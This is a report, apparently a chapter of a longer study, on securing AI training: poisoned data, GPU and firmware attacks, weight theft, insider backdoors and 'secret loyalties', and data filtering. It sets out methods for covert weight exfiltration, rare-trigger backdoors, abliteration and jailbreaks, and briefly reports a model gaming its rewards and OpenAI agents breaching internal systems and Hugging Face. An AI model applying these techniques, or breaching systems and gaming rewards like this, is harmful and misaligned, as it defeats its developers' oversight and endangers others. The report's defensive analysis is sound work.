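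Poisoned data creates a similar problem when a supplier sells the same tasks or examples to several laboratories, because one tampered batch can reach all their models. A laboratory that compared its model's behaviour with a competitor's might find the same fault in both and mistake it for normal behaviour.

The attack on Mercor also passed through two other suppliers, LiteLLM and Trivy, so a laboratory could have banned both from its own machines and still had its data at risk. Mercor may soon have more customers. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company hopes to win business from Chinese model developers. Testing companies are another shared dependency. According to Ofonagoro's (2026) *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, incidents at all three developers reportedly involved a single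 outside firm.

A laboratory can keep a supplier and still reduce its exposure by having contractors work on the laboratory's own platform, as many of Mercor's customers did. The laboratory then has to manage accounts for a large and changing group of outsiders, which creates other risks.

### Schedulers, containers, chips and firmware

Attackers have used weaknesses in schedulers against real clusters. Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work across machines, by default ran any job sent to it, because its makers intended it for closed networks. Many owners put it on the open internet anyway. The security company Oligo reported one campaign against such clusters in March 2024 and a second in November 2025, when it counted more than 200,000 exposed Ray servers. The attackers mostly used the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, but the same access would have let them copy or alter models. Slurm,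 a scheduler common on research clusters, had a flaw that let someone with limited management rights promote a user to administrator. Its makers fixed the flaw in May 2025, and no victims are publicly known.

In July 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz showed that a hostile container could escape through Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the GPU, and take control of the whole machine. On a machine shared by several cloud customers, this would expose the other customers' data and models. Nvidia released a fix at the same time.

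Attacks on GPU memory are also laboratory work so far. In 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto presented GPUHammer, which reads certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. One flipped bit can matter a great deal because of how computers store weights. A common 16-bit format represents a weight as

(−1)^s × 2^(e−15) × (1 + m/1024)

where s, e and m are whole numbers stored in 1, 5 and 10 bits. The highest bit of e is worth 16, so switching it on multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768. In the Toronto experiment, a single flip of this kind cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

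The attacker needed to run a program on the same GPU as the victim. The attack produced bit flips on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card, but none on the A100, a data-centre card. It was also tested on a finished model, and the effect on training would probably be different. A weight that suddenly grew 65,536-fold would usually make the training error jump, and the developer could return to an earlier checkpoint. The technique therefore looks better suited to sabotage than to planting a backdoor. Error-correcting memory repairs single flips, but on the A6000 it takes up 6.25 per cent of the memory and slows some AI work by as much as 10 per cent.

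A more patient attacker might target firmware. In an October 2026 report, the security company Eclypsium argued that hackers could sabotage a model by tampering with the firmware and software of the computers that run it. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes the company's example of a subtle change that could "bias the model toward weakening certificate validation", a check that programs use to confirm the identity of the systems they connect to. Eclypsium sells protection against firmware attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Its example concerns models in use, although training relies on the same kinds of machine.

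In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting a flaw that Eclypsium had found in the management controllers of many servers. These small separate computers let administrators control a server remotely, even when it is switched off, so taking over a server this way is a real threat. Using that access to change a model's behaviour in a chosen way is much harder, because the attacker has to find the right numbers among billions while they are in use, and no publicly documented attack has done it.

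### Defences and their cost to researchers

Attacks seen so far have mostly relied on malicious packages, exposed schedulers and stolen passwords, and defending against these takes fairly little effort. Measured boot and confidential computing take more, and are most useful to developers who share machines with strangers or expect attacks by states.

Developers can pin the libraries they install, just as they pin downloaded models. Pinning by hash is safest, because someone who takes over a project can sometimes attach an old version label to new files. Large developers often also keep a mirror, an internal store of approved packages, and have their machines install only from there. LiteLLM's developers plan to wait before adopting any new version of a package. A one-day wait would have kept out both hostile versions of LiteLLM. However, waiting delays security fixes and prevents researchers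 from trying a library on the day it appears. It also works only if somebody else installs or scans the new version first. A training environment must also be secured against threats from inside. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, OpenAI's own agents misused an internal package store and went on to breach Hugging Face in July 2026.

Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use a stolen password. LiteLLM is replacing its permanent publishing passwords with short-lived ones that PyPI issues for each release. Such credentials are awkward for long training runs. If they lasted an hour, each machine in a 56-day run like Olmo 3's would have to renew them 1,344 times, and a fault in the renewal service could stop the run from saving checkpoints. Short-lived credentials also don't stop malware that uses them immediately, so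 a hostile scanner in the same environment as the publishing step could still publish a package.

LiteLLM is splitting its build into isolated environments for security scans, publishing and each of two kinds of tests. A training team can similarly put data collection, everyday experiments, the main run and the stored weights on separate networks. This limits what one compromised program can reach and makes the weights harder to steal. But researchers then have to move files through controlled gateways, and a bug is harder to trace when the person investigating it can't log in to the machine where it occurred.

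Limits on outgoing traffic can stop malware from sending out stolen data. A firewall that allows only approved addresses would have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending passwords to its look-alike site. A firewall that blocks only known bad addresses might have missed the site because it was new. Address lookups need controls too, since the hostile torchtriton package sent its data through them. With an approved list, someone must approve each new tool or data source before it works. Data collection and agents that learn on the live web need such broad access that they should run on separate machines.

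Measured boot checks firmware and system software as a machine starts. Before each component runs, the one before it computes the component's hash and adds it to a running record in a security chip:

new record = hash(old record, hash of the component)

Measured boot keeps a record of the components a machine loads as it starts. Software can add to this record but can't set it to a value of its choice, so a changed component leads to a different final value. A central server checks that value against a list of approved ones and withholds data and keys from the machine if it doesn't match. Every legitimate update also changes the value, so somebody has to maintain the list, and expensive GPUs may stand idle when it is out of date. Measured boot doesn't detect flaws in approved firmware or attacks that begin after the machine has started.

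Confidential computing uses the hardware to shield a program's memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the cloud company's administrators. Recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs support it. It slows work that often moves data between the main processor and the GPU, because the machine has to encrypt each transfer, and it restricts the tools that engineers use to find faults and bottlenecks. The protection is also incomplete. TEE.fail, an attack that academic researchers published in October 2025, extracted secret keys from the Intel and AMD versions with equipment costing less than $1,000, though it required physical access to the server. A malicious library that the developer installs also runs inside the protected area, where it can read the same data and weights as the training program.

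## Theft of weights and sabotage by insiders

Isolated networks and short-lived passwords keep outsiders away from a training run, but the people working on it need access. A dishonest employee, or an outsider who steals an engineer's login, can use that access to copy the model or change it.

### What a thief can take

Checkpoints are the most valuable files in a running project. In its report on securing model weights, RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

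Stolen weights also lack most of the developer's safeguards. Filters, usage monitoring and account bans work on the developer's servers and affect only requests sent there. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable runs behind broader filters and Anthropic released Mythos only to invited customers. Anyone who stole Fable's weights would therefore have Mythos too. Refusals learned in training are part of the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them. A checkpoint from the end of pretraining has had no safety training, though most of the work of training the model is already done.

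Developers can't simply delete old checkpoints, because they sometimes need to return to one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview in February, after the model began gaming its rewards, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

Training code and data recipes (lists of sources, proportions and filters) are harder to contain than weights because the files are much smaller and more people need them for their daily work. Unpublished methods are even harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal them and notes that a thief can learn some methods from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Someone who steals only methods still needs data and computing power to use them. But the methods can improve every model the thief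 builds afterwards, while a stolen checkpoint soon falls behind newer models.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report drew on interviews with 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights. It also defined five security levels, each of which includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access controls, regular software updates |
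| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
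| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Networks cut off from the outside, and hardware that developers have yet to build |

SL3 is the first level meant to protect against insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a developer at SL2. RAND judged that developers could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they prioritized them. These include storing all copies of the weights in a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. The top level requires protection from the most capable attackers, which RAND concluded was "currently not feasible" for internet-connected models, as quoted by SecurityWeek. RAND expected the necessary hardware and isolated networks to take years to develop. A first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026.

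The FAR.AI talk *Security* notes that developers don't publish a rating on this scale. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND levels from 2 to 4 for different dangerous capabilities but doesn't say which level the company has reached. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes its security controls in its own terms.

Anthropic has published more. Its own ASL-3 standard, first applied in May 2025, has a similar name to RAND's SL3, but its scope excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers that target the company specifically. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights, but can't guarantee how well its defences will work against future attackers. In May 2026 it was sceptical that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how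 much such networks slow work down, and planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic does not claim in any of this to have reached SL4 or SL5.

### How long a model takes to leave

Model weights are harder to steal because they are large. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt argued that a developer could cap the total data leaving its servers, so that even an attacker in full control of the servers couldn't get the model out quickly.

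A model with one trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, makes a 2-terabyte file. The table gives the time needed to transfer the file out at full size and after compression.

| Outgoing rate | Full size (2 TB) | 4 times smaller | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 20 days | 5 days | 30 hours | 4.8 hours |
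| 1 gigabyte a day | 5.5 years | 1.4 years | 125 days | 20 days |

The first row is for an ordinary fast connection with no cap, the second for a strict cap that the thief uses in full, and the third for a thief trying to stay hidden. Fourfold compression is common in models that companies run for customers. The larger factors come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). A thief can compress a model more than a company would because the thief doesn't need the compressed model to run efficiently and can repair the damage later by fine-tuning.

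The evidence for compressing weights by a factor of 16 is better than the evidence for a factor of 100. The team compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, to 1.15 bits per weight, a factor of 14, and retrained it on a billion tokens. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test was then only 1.6 per cent lower. A version with 7 billion weights, compressed to 1.52 bits per weight and retrained far less, scored 48.5 per cent on the same test, while Qwen's developers report about 70 per cent for the original. The team based the figures of 100 and above on how closely the compressed weights of a larger Llama model matched the originals, but nobody tested whether the compressed model still worked.

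Brown and colleagues also modelled the chance of getting caught. In their scenario the attacker controls a server that answers customers and hides pieces of the model in replies to fake accounts. If c is the factor by which compression shrinks the file, the theft takes

T = M ÷ (c × E × N × s)

days, where M is the size of the model, E the data each account receives per day, N the number of fake accounts and s the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a probability p of noticing on any given day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. At 1 gigabyte a day and p = 1 per cent, the full file has about one chance in 500 million. Compressed 16 times, it has a 28 per cent chance.

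A cap on outgoing data can't be lower than what customers need. The post *text compression can help secure model weights* estimates that OpenAI sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day, so a cap that allows this would delay the theft of a 2-terabyte model by only two days. A related paper, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), proposes compressing the text sent to customers before it leaves, since text compresses better than weights. Its best lossless method cut chatbot replies to about 9 per cent of their size. That would lower the cap to 90 gigabytes a day and lengthen the delay to 22 days, but a thief who compressed the weights 16 times would need only about a day and a half. The thief would have to use the whole connection to move that fast, and customers would notice that they were getting no replies.

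A training cluster has no customers, so the developer can set its upload limit far lower, though finished checkpoints must still travel to the servers that will run them. Rinberg reports that Anthropic has adopted upload limits, and by August 2026 its computing clusters blocked all outgoing traffic by default. These limits don't stop someone from carrying out a disk, and they don't protect methods that fit in a few pages. For thefts that succeed, Brown and colleagues recommend a forensic watermark, an inexpensive hidden mark in the weights that shows which copy leaked but doesn't help recover the model.

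### People who already had access

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison. For about a year from May 2022, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages about the chips, networks and software of Google's AI data centres to a personal account, while making plans with technology companies in China. According to the indictment, Ding first pasted the text into a notes program, which helped avoid immediate detection. Google had records of the uploads but found them only when it searched the account's history in late December 2023, after Ding had resigned.

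The known leaks of weights also began with authorised access. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and perhaps two. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and somebody posted it online within about a week. In early 2024 an employee of a customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked one of Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive said the copy carried a watermark.

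Insiders can also use a model without taking its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological weapons requests, though the contractors took no weights. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026 and closed the route the same day.

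Public cases of sabotage are rarer. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for maliciously interfering with a research team's training runs, and later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company said its commercial models were unaffected. The team could see the disruption in its failed experiments, but a saboteur who wanted the model to appear to work normally would have been harder to find.

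### Planting a loyalty

RAND's 2024 report covers only theft, not tampering. Dave Banerjee (2026), of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that this is a serious gap. If a few coding agents write most new software, a state that alters one of them could weaken programs across an economy without breaking into each company. Perfect protection against theft wouldn't help if somebody had already changed the training data.

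The mildest version is a political slant, which Banerjee considers fairly easy to detect because it shows up in many answers. A backdoor is more severe, and the most severe is a secret loyalty, in which the model serves an attacker's interests in many situations, needs no trigger and hides what it is doing. Banerjee thinks current models cannot do this but expects later ones to be able to, and fears that a loyal model could pass the loyalty on to its successors.

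An insider can plant a backdoor with little effort. Outsiders have to get poisoned examples past filters they can't see, but an insider can read the filters, write examples that pass them, and add those examples late, when little training remains to weaken their effect. Fewer than 100 examples were enough to plant a simple behaviour in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But in *Kerkoporta*, it took much more poison to make coding agents misbehave reliably on unfamiliar work. A loyalty would have to hold on almost any work, and no experiment has yet shown one that does.

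Banerjee points out that a backdoor with a common trigger will probably turn up in testing, while one with an obscure trigger affects few users. If the trigger occurs in one request in 1,000 and the developer runs 10,000 realistic tests, the chance that none of them contains it is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If it occurs in one request in a million, that chance rises to 99 per cent. A service that handles a billion requests a day would still set off the rarer trigger about 1,000 times daily, so the trade-off is less reassuring at that scale. Banerjee also notes that an attacker could place the trigger only in the code of organisations already under attack. Even when a test contains the trigger, somebody has to recognise the result as sabotage, which is difficult when it is a subtle bug of the kind that coding agents also write by accident.

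Banerjee is more optimistic about detecting direct changes to the weights, because developers record the model's error at each checkpoint and would see a sudden jump. This is true for crude damage, such as random noise, but less convincing for a short extra round of fine-tuning, since the backdoored agents that Hu's team trained scored as well as clean ones. Comparing hashes would reveal that someone had swapped a finished model for another, but it wouldn't expose tampering during training, when the weights are supposed to change at every step.

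Banerjee also proposes running the whole training set through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, which could expose both the backdoor and its trigger. By the usual rule of thumb, running a token through a model takes a third as much computing as training on it. For the larger Olmo 3, that would cost somewhat less than $1 million, not counting the cost of generating and checking answers. The check also requires a copy of the data that the attacker couldn't edit.

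The concern about secret loyalties rests on two assumptions, about which Banerjee is openly uncertain: that training can reliably instil a disposition, and that others can't easily prove it is there. The two are hard to satisfy together, because an attacker who wants to be sure that the loyalty took hold has to test for it, and the developer could run similar tests. The attacker does have the advantage of knowing whose interests to ask about. A successor model might also inherit the loyalty. So far, the hidden transfer of traits through harmless-looking text has required a teacher and student that started from the same weights, so a successor trained from scratch would be less exposed to that route. A loyal model would have other routes if it helped to write the successor's training code or select its data.

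The experimental evidence therefore justifies including backdoors planted by insiders in a risk assessment now. The possibility of secret loyalties is a reason to protect the training data and keep reliable records of it, but nobody can yet defend an estimate of how likely they are.

### Two-person approval, logs and vetting

An insider needs read access to steal weights and write access to sabotage training, so a developer has to control both. RAND's SL3 calls for more than one person to approve sensitive access to the weights. The same rule can cover changes to the training data and code.

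Suppose each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to betray the company, independently of the others. If 200 people can each copy the weights alone, the chance that at least one of them is willing is 18 per cent. If copying the weights takes two people, the chance that at least two are willing is 1.7 per cent. Cutting access to 20 people who can each act alone gives a similar figure, 2 per cent, and combining the two measures brings it to about 1 in 5,000. The real benefit is smaller, because a state can recruit two people, an intruder can steal two logins, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it. Human reviewers made a similar mistake when Anthropic screened its reinforcement learning tasks for flaws, sometimes dismissing correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

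Access logs deter people who expect to be caught and let investigators work out what a thief took. Someone has to examine the logs during a theft to stop it, which Google did not do in Ding's case. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its after-the-fact monitoring still didn't cover all employees and all use of sensitive clusters. The company aims by January 2027 to have central records of all critical development work and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI agents. The search system will also need protection from insiders.

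Vetting can catch a false identity or an undisclosed employer. It works less well on people who change after they join, and Ding had worked at Google for three years before the copying began. Bribery and extortion, both on RAND's list of threats, can affect people with clean records, so RAND's SL3 adds a continuing insider threat programme. Strict vetting also shrinks the pool of researchers in a field that recruits worldwide.

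Researchers object that these security measures slow them down, and Anthropic's experience suggests they are right. In the hardening campaign that began in April 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, rotated some researchers out of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and paused most new product features. But the restrictions don't have to affect everyone equally. RAND notes that most work with a model doesn't require unrestricted access to the full weights, so researchers can use an interface that lets them run the model but not copy it. A developer can require two-person approval for exporting a checkpoint, changing the main run's data or altering its code, and exempt small experiments. Researchers who study the weights themselves will still be the most restricted.

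### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment", according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident prompted the decision.

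Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and related work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It is replacing third-party software with its own code to make the weights harder to steal, and OpenAI said it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026).

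Amodei calls a six-week delay to the training run "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outside forecasters think it will matter much less for safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, describes the AI Futures Project's model, which estimates that dangerous capabilities will be delayed by a median of two to three days, although the forecasters consider that slightly too low. The two views are compatible because other research continues during the six weeks, so most of the progress that would have fed into the model still happens. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on post-training anyway, and no public evidence settles the question.

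These estimates measure lost time but not how much harder the weights will be to steal. Anthropic's earlier campaign started in April, and most teams did not meet its goals until early summer. The target date for its current list of security improvements is July 2027. Six weeks is enough to finish some of them before the new model's first checkpoints exist, but Anthropic will have to make the rest during the run.

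## Training choices that limit misuse of the finished model

Even if a developer keeps attackers out of its training run, the finished model can help them attack someone else. Filters and account bans don't prevent misuse of weights that someone has stolen or the developer has published, so some developers also try to train models in ways that limit misuse.

### AI agents in real attacks

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers combine hacking frameworks, which let a model plan and carry out an intrusion, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. The framework attracting the most attention was ARTEX, the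 tool behind the malware that leaked its own keys on Hugging Face.

The FBI followed on 5 December with a warning about campaigns against government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure since at least October. It named no victims, but Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that CISA had already responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). ThreatRoundup also cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after GitHub removed the tool on 8 October. Some belong to researchers, but GitHub clearly removed the tool too late to stop it from spreading.

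These warnings show that misuse is happening, but they don't show how much of it depends on open-weight models. In the Hugging Face case, ARTEX ran on GPT-5.4, a proprietary model. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Limiting what models can do would make such attacks slower and more expensive, but would not remove the weaknesses.

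### Why refusals are easy to remove

Near the end of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of what it learned in pretraining intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal workings could determine whether it refused. Anyone with the weights can disable that part, a technique called abliteration, or train the model to comply.

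Refusals can achieve little when they are easy to bypass or remove, as they are in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models running behind Anthropic's safeguards. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. On a test of attacks against known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders.

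Most people who want a model without refusals can use one that someone else has made. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published by Transformer in November, reports that in July the hub held more than 6,500 models labelled abliterated, uncensored or "heretic", and that many more remain. The count misses unlabelled models and doesn't show how people use the models it includes.

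Hugging Face bans models designed for break-ins or writing malicious code, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for either. In October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking, while similar models stayed up. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but that Hugging Face makes the results available to everyone. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, calls safety training "censorship" and says that removing it simply makes a model answer questions.

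### Removing dangerous knowledge before pretraining

Removing a model's refusals won't reveal dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. O'Brien's team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. For safety, they used a public set of questions on related but fairly harmless knowledge as a stand-in.

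Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for words on a list of technical terms and kept any document that contained fewer than two of them, which was more than 90 per cent of the data. The second was a small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, which judged whether the remaining documents were really about the unwanted topics. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. (Filters against poison have a harder job, because an attacker can disguise the text.)

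The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. For most of the data, they used only the word list and removed every document it flagged, 8.42 per cent of the total. For the last 50 billion tokens, they compared this approach with the full filter. The word list alone removed 9.36 per cent of these documents and the full filter removed 4.96 per cent, so the second stage kept nearly half of the documents the word list flagged.

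The original multiple-choice test was unreliable because a model could score 46 per cent by always picking the longest of four answers. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, and added a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

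To simulate an attack, the team then retrained the models on 305 million tokens of the missing biology. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best post-training methods. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the post-training protections but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. A company that adapts a model for its own work could therefore remove post-training protections by accident.

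In absolute terms, this isn't much protection. The attack took two processors about 17 hours, which would cost less than $140 at $4 an hour per processor. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training data is the greater obstacle, since the dataset and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make. That argument is weaker where the data is public. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left viral genomes out of its training data, but other researchers improved some of its risky abilities by fine-tuning it on such genomes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that Evo 2 has no unfiltered version for comparison, so nobody knows how much the filter achieved.

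Filtering failed when O'Brien and colleagues put the missing material in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. A model with a search tool could find such text itself. The researchers note that a person could use the same tool, so the model may add little. This argument is more convincing for someone looking up a fact than for a beginner who needs a difficult paper explained.

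Circuit breaking is a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal response to harmful material. Combining it with filtering stopped the models from using the summaries, but every defence failed when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text.

Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, whereas a model can be rude or obey a harmful request without any specific knowledge.

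### What Moonshot's filter left behind

Hacking takes skill as well as knowledge. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tested how far removing data could reduce hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model built on its earlier Kimi K3. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed this ability rising during later training, although nobody had set out to teach it. The company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

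Moonshot then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and counted how many it could exploit within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
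| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (rival open-weight model) | 85.7% |

Without the removal of the security material, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that rise by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. It also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, so the point difference understates the effect near the top of the scale. But most of the improvement remained, which suggests that it came from general ability. A model that can read unfamiliar code, form a theory about a fault and test it repeatedly has most of what it needs to exploit the fault.

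Part of the remaining skill may come from security texts that K3 learned in pretraining. Removing those texts from the pretraining data might work better, but K3 had the same pretraining and solved only a third of the tasks. The later training evidently made the model much better at using what it knew. Making a model poor at hacking would probably also make it worse at programming.

Moonshot's stated aim was more modest. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The removal may have been worthwhile by that standard, but it makes little difference to an attacker who can download DeepSeek's model instead. The 81 per cent score was also measured before any retraining, and by 11 November, a week after the weights came out, someone was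 advertising an "unrestricted" version on Hugging Face.

### Unlearning and resistance to tampering

Pretraining a large model again is expensive, so many researchers have tried to remove unwanted knowledge from the finished model. In unlearning, the developer trains the model to perform badly on unwanted material while keeping its other abilities. The results rarely last, and according to the protein-model paper, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can restore the lost ability at negligible cost.

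Developers can also try to make the model resist retraining by simulating an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusting the weights to make that fine-tuning less effective. In tests before *Deep Ignorance*, one well-known method, TAR, made models less fluent and still resisted fine-tuning poorly. *TamperBench* (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models and found that current defences largely failed. Post-training also had opposite effects on resistance in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, so a result from one family may not apply to another. Even a defence that withstands fine-tuning may leave harmful knowledge in the model, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) shows that attackers can then recover it without retraining.

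Filtering's advantage over unlearning depends on how finely the developer filters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medical text as the unwanted material and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, undoing the effect of filtering out whole documents took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method, and undoing the effect of filtering out individual tokens took 13 times as many. The advantage of document filtering was far smaller than the tenfold difference in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments used different subjects, unlearning methods and measures of success, so neither ratio is a safe general estimate.

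Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression in *DETER*. Between ordinary training steps, they added steps that adjusted the weights to make medical text harder to predict. To restore normal performance in a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

| Protection | Model size | Result under retraining |
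|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 1.8 billion | Took 1.5 to 13 times fewer tokens to undo than filtering |
| Circuit breaking | 6.9 billion | Faded quickly, even under harmless fine-tuning |
| Filtering | 6.9 billion | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps |
| Filtering with suppression | 1 billion | Took over 20 times as many tokens to undo as filtering alone |

The evidence therefore favours acting early, but it comes from small models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the largest model in the table. The token-filtering experiments suggest that filtering's advantage over unlearning grows with model size. In the same experiments, larger models needed less retraining, relative to the computing power used for pretraining, to recover what the filter had removed. For a very large model, that smaller share could still be a lot of computing, and nobody has measured it.

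### Protecting fine-tuning services

Some developers fine-tune their proprietary models for customers. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private copy that the customer can use but not download. A customer can use this service to train away the model's refusals, much as they could with an open-weight model, but the developer knows who the customer is and can examine both the examples and the fine-tuned model.

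Customer checks make most sense for the most dangerous abilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software flaws. A developer can also require registration for fine-tuning and ask what the customer wants the model for. Registration is less useful if an approved customer passes the access on, and the resellers that the NCSC mentions show there is a market for it.

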